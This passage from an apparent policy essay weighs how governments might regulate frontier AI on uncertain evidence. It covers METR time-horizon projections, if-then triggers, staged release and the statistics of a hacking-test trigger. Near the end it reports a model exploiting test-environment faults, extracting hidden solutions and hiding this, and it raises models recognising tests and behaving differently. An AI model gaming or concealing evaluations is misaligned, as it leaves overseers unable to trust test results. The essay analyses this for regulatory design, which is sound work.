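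Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report. The report's definition of evidence includes simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, as well as harm that has already happened. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. The report recommends that governments use the evidence they have and adopt rules that create more.

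In practice, both camps want disclosure, independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. Bommasani and colleagues show how much disclosure could add. In a 2024 index of major developers, companies were least open about the effects of their released models, which is what an observing government would want to know about. They scored an average of 15 per cent for openness on this, compared with 34 per cent on training data.

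The camps disagree about restrictions. The 2024 article argues that a government should have strong evidence before it does something drastic, whereas Casper and colleagues think a lack of evidence doesn't settle the matter. Bommasani and colleagues also want policy to centre on marginal risk, but Casper and colleagues answer that any forecast of a future model's marginal risk is partly speculation. Either camp's proposals would give the official with the flaw-finding model better information, but neither camp tells her whether to allow the release.

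Good information also doesn't guarantee a response. According to Bommasani and colleagues, researchers described 339 computer-related crimes in 1976 and suggested ways to make systems safer. Twelve years later, the Morris worm, a program written by a student, spread to 5 to 10 per cent of machines on the internet within a day. The authorities prosecuted the student, but policymakers kept responding to single incidents instead of fixing the underlying design. By the time the internet had become a commercial network, its weaknesses were very hard to remove.

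### Early on weak evidence, or late on strong

Waiting improves some of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. Yet the models scored about as well as before on standard tests. An official who relied on those tests would have approved the models, but might have caught the problem by studying them in use.

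If a regulator waits to see how a model is used, hospitals, banks and schools might all have built it into their work by the time she acts. She would then face Collingridge's problem of late correction, in which a technology is hard to change once it is widely used. Waiting can also leave her with less evidence than she hoped for, because companies may keep what they learn to themselves and have little incentive to study harm to other people.

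### What can change in 18 months?

If a government collected data on the flaw-finding model for six months and then spent twelve months writing a rule, that would be quick by some standards. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968.

To estimate how far AI might advance in those 18 months, we can use METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

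growth = 2^(months that pass ÷ months per doubling)

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

| Doubling time | Growth of the time horizon in 18 months |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 6-fold |
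| 4 months | 23-fold |
| 89 days | About 70-fold |

If the best models could handle one-hour tasks when the government began collecting data, then by the time the rule took effect they would handle six-hour tasks at the slowest of these rates and 23-hour tasks at the middle one. AISI's 20-hour simulated attack would come within their reach before the rule took effect only at the faster rates. This comparison is rough because METR and AISI use different tasks.

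The doubling times are uncertain. METR's interval for the period since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which would mean 11-fold to 35-fold growth in 18 months. The choice of tasks also matters, since METR's earlier set gave 165 days for the same period. And METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thinks take at least eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest.

The newest models are the hardest to measure because they can do nearly everything in the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) added that errors in the assumed length of tasks may inflate the figures for the best models. One correction would lower them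 by about 30 per cent, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. If the correction applied only to the later model, 23-fold growth would become about 16-fold.

Progress on these tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on other work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by sight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of real tasks AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. He attributes the gap to the tests, which favour tidy problems that a computer can mark.

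If Naam is right, governments have more time to study AI's effects on ordinary office work. Hacking may be an exception because a break-in, like METR's tasks, either succeeds or fails, but people defend real networks, which makes the work messier. A model that can do tasks 23 times as long isn't 23 times as harmful, so the calculation shows only that the official's rule may describe a model few people still use.

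The same warning applies to early restrictions. Bengio and colleagues note that many rules cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but that developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers. A threshold set 18 months ago could therefore miss a dangerous new model.

Most of the 18 months is spent writing the rule rather than observing. If the rule already existed and the government needed only two weeks to apply it, the whole process would take six and a half months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow about threefold in that period instead of 23-fold over 18 months. With monthly data as well, it would grow by about 30 per cent. The government was able to act against Fable 5 within three days of its release because the Commerce Department already had the power to do so.

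### Deciding in advance

A trigger is a finding, specified in advance, that obliges an authority or a developer to act. The NTIA's thresholds were weaker, since crossing one would only have made officials consider acting. A trigger saves time because people argue about the response before the finding is made. It also lets people who disagree about the danger cooperate. Someone who doubts that a model will ever break into a hospital's computers on its own has little to lose by agreeing on what to do if one does.

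Many companies have made promises of this kind, known as if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The frameworks differ in what counts as crossing a threshold and in what the company must then do, and outsiders have no established way to check a company's decision that a risk is acceptable. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote after METR's study of Anthropic that the company seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. As an outsider, she can't make the company respond.

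Temporary powers reduce the harm of acting on weak evidence. A law could let an agency restrict a model for 30 days on modest evidence and require stronger evidence for each renewal. If the agency found nothing more, the restriction would lapse without anyone admitting a mistake. But the company holds much of the evidence and might wait for the 30 days to pass, so the law should not count days when the company is withholding records. Such powers suit dangers that a test can reveal within weeks, but they would be useless for slow effects such as those on hiring.

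Staged release gives observers time to learn before everyone has the model. For the flaw-finding model, the first stage might give access to 200 hospitals and security firms for six weeks. Before the second stage began, the company would report how many flaws these users had found, how many they had repaired, and whether anyone had stolen access. The questions need to be set in advance, or the company can choose whichever figures look best. An authority will also have trouble getting a careful report if it can't delay the second stage.

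Trusted access gives vetted users abilities that the public doesn't get. It can be the first stage of a wider release or a permanent arrangement. If a model can find software flaws, trusted access gives defenders a head start, but whoever chooses the defenders decides which hospitals get that head start.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds no published criteria for the "trusted partners" who would get early access under President Trump's June order. It recommends that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A small hospital could then check whether it qualified, and the public could see whether the government was showing favouritism.

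### What two companies' restricted releases revealed

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public. Outsiders learned a good deal about its capabilities from AISI's simulated attack and then from METR, which added the model to its chart in May with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

Those tests didn't show what the defenders had done with the model. To judge whether the head start was worth the delay, an official would need to know how many serious flaws the defenders repaired, and how many of those repairs reached hospitals before attackers had comparable tools.

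Officials also learn very little about misuse from a restricted release. Anthropic chose the users because it thought they were unlikely to attack anyone. If 200 careful security teams use a model for six weeks without causing harm, that is almost no evidence about what criminals would do with it. The first stage can reveal accidents, stolen accounts and faults in the model, but not how dangerous a wider release would be.

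OpenAI used tiers for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reserving the model's strongest cyber abilities for vetted users. This can produce more evidence than a release to defenders alone, because anyone with an ordinary account can test what the public tier refuses, and the company can see how people try to get past the refusals. Outsiders still can't see how vetted users behave unless OpenAI or the users tell them. A public body could fill this gap by requiring the same short report on each tier, covering the number of users, refused requests, confirmed misuse and accounts closed.

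### A trigger for the flaw-finding model

Suppose the company has released the flaw-finding model through its own service. The best open-weight model already breaks into a simulated hospital in 10 per cent of attempts, so another model at that level would add little danger. The official decides that 30 per cent would be intolerable for a model open to the public, and sets the threshold between those two rates.

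| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of 50 attempts in which the model takes control of patient records on a secret simulated network with human defenders |
| Threshold | At least 10 successes out of 50 |
| Who checks | A public testing body runs the test, and a separate team repeats it |
| Automatic response | If both teams reach the threshold, the company has one day to limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted defenders for 30 days |
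| Appeal | An independent panel rules within ten days on whether the test was sound; the limit stays in force meanwhile |

The testing body would run the test before release, after every substantial update and whenever an incident report suggested that the model had new abilities. If each team took two weeks, the company would have to act within 29 days. Two weeks is realistic, since METR usually needs at least one or two weeks for its own tests. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by about 18 per cent in those 29 days.

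The response leaves the model available for everything except hacking. The limit ends after 30 days unless the agency publishes evidence for renewing it, and the panel can lift it earlier if the company fixes the problem. For an open-weight model, the testing body would have to finish testing before the company published the weights.

Separating the testers from the agency that sets the threshold makes it easier to catch mistakes. Under the June order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for review and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to check the assessments, because they don't depend on AI companies for money. That would protect the centres from company pressure but not fully from government pressure, since they already work under Defense Department contracts.

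### How the trigger could fail

Chance alone would cause some false alarms. A model whose true success rate is 10 per cent has about a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least 10 times in 50. If the government tested 40 such models a year and relied on one team, it should expect about one false alarm a year. Having a second team repeat the test reduces the chance to about 1 in 1,700 for each model, provided the two teams' errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, because if the simulated network has a security hole that no real hospital would have, both teams will get the same wrong answer.

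A false alarm would do real damage. Large hospitals on the list of vetted defenders would keep the model's full abilities, but a clinic that had never applied, perhaps because it didn't know it needed to, would lose them for up to 30 days.

The repeat test also makes the trigger more likely to miss a dangerous model. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of falling below the threshold in one test, and about an 8 per cent chance of doing so in at least one of two. With only ten attempts and a threshold of two successes, a single test would miss this model 15 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm for the safer model 26 per cent of the time. The official can reduce both errors by paying for more attempts.

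More attempts won't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A model might do badly against hospital networks but well against a water company's, or become dangerous only when someone connects it to a new tool. It might also recognise the test and behave differently. The official therefore needs a second trigger based on use, such as two confirmed break-ins within 30 days in which the model carried out most of the attack. That trigger would come too late for the first two victims, and it depends on someone discovering the model's part in the attacks.

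Companies could exploit chance as well. If a company submitted ten slightly different versions of the dangerous model, each with an 8 per cent chance of escaping the trigger, the chance that at least one would escape is

1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 57 per cent

The testing body should therefore combine the results for closely related versions instead of starting over with each one. It should also keep the simulated network secret and change it regularly, so that a company can't train a model to fail on that network alone.

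A model can make a test result unreliable without any help from its developer. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. If a law had set a trigger at 20 hours, OpenAI and the government could each have chosen a scoring method that gave the answer it wanted.

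The rule must therefore specify in advance how to treat cheating. For most skills, an answer obtained by cheating should count as a failure. But in a hacking test, a model that breaks into the computer grading it has shown much of the ability that worries the official, so the testing body should investigate before it discards the result.

Finally, the authority might decline to act. The company could threaten to move its investment abroad, or a minister could decide that a rival country would benefit from the delay. If the trigger permits the agency to restrict the model but doesn't require it to, the agency can keep asking for another test, as the companies in Casper and colleagues' examples kept asking for more research.

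A law can make this harder by having the restriction take effect unless the agency cancels it in writing, with reasons. It could also let a hospital or a state government ask a court to enforce the restriction. The agency might still have a good reason to cancel, for instance if an equally capable open-weight model had appeared that week and hospitals urgently needed the better tool to defend themselves. But it would have to defend that decision in public, and others could compare the decision with the testing body's result.
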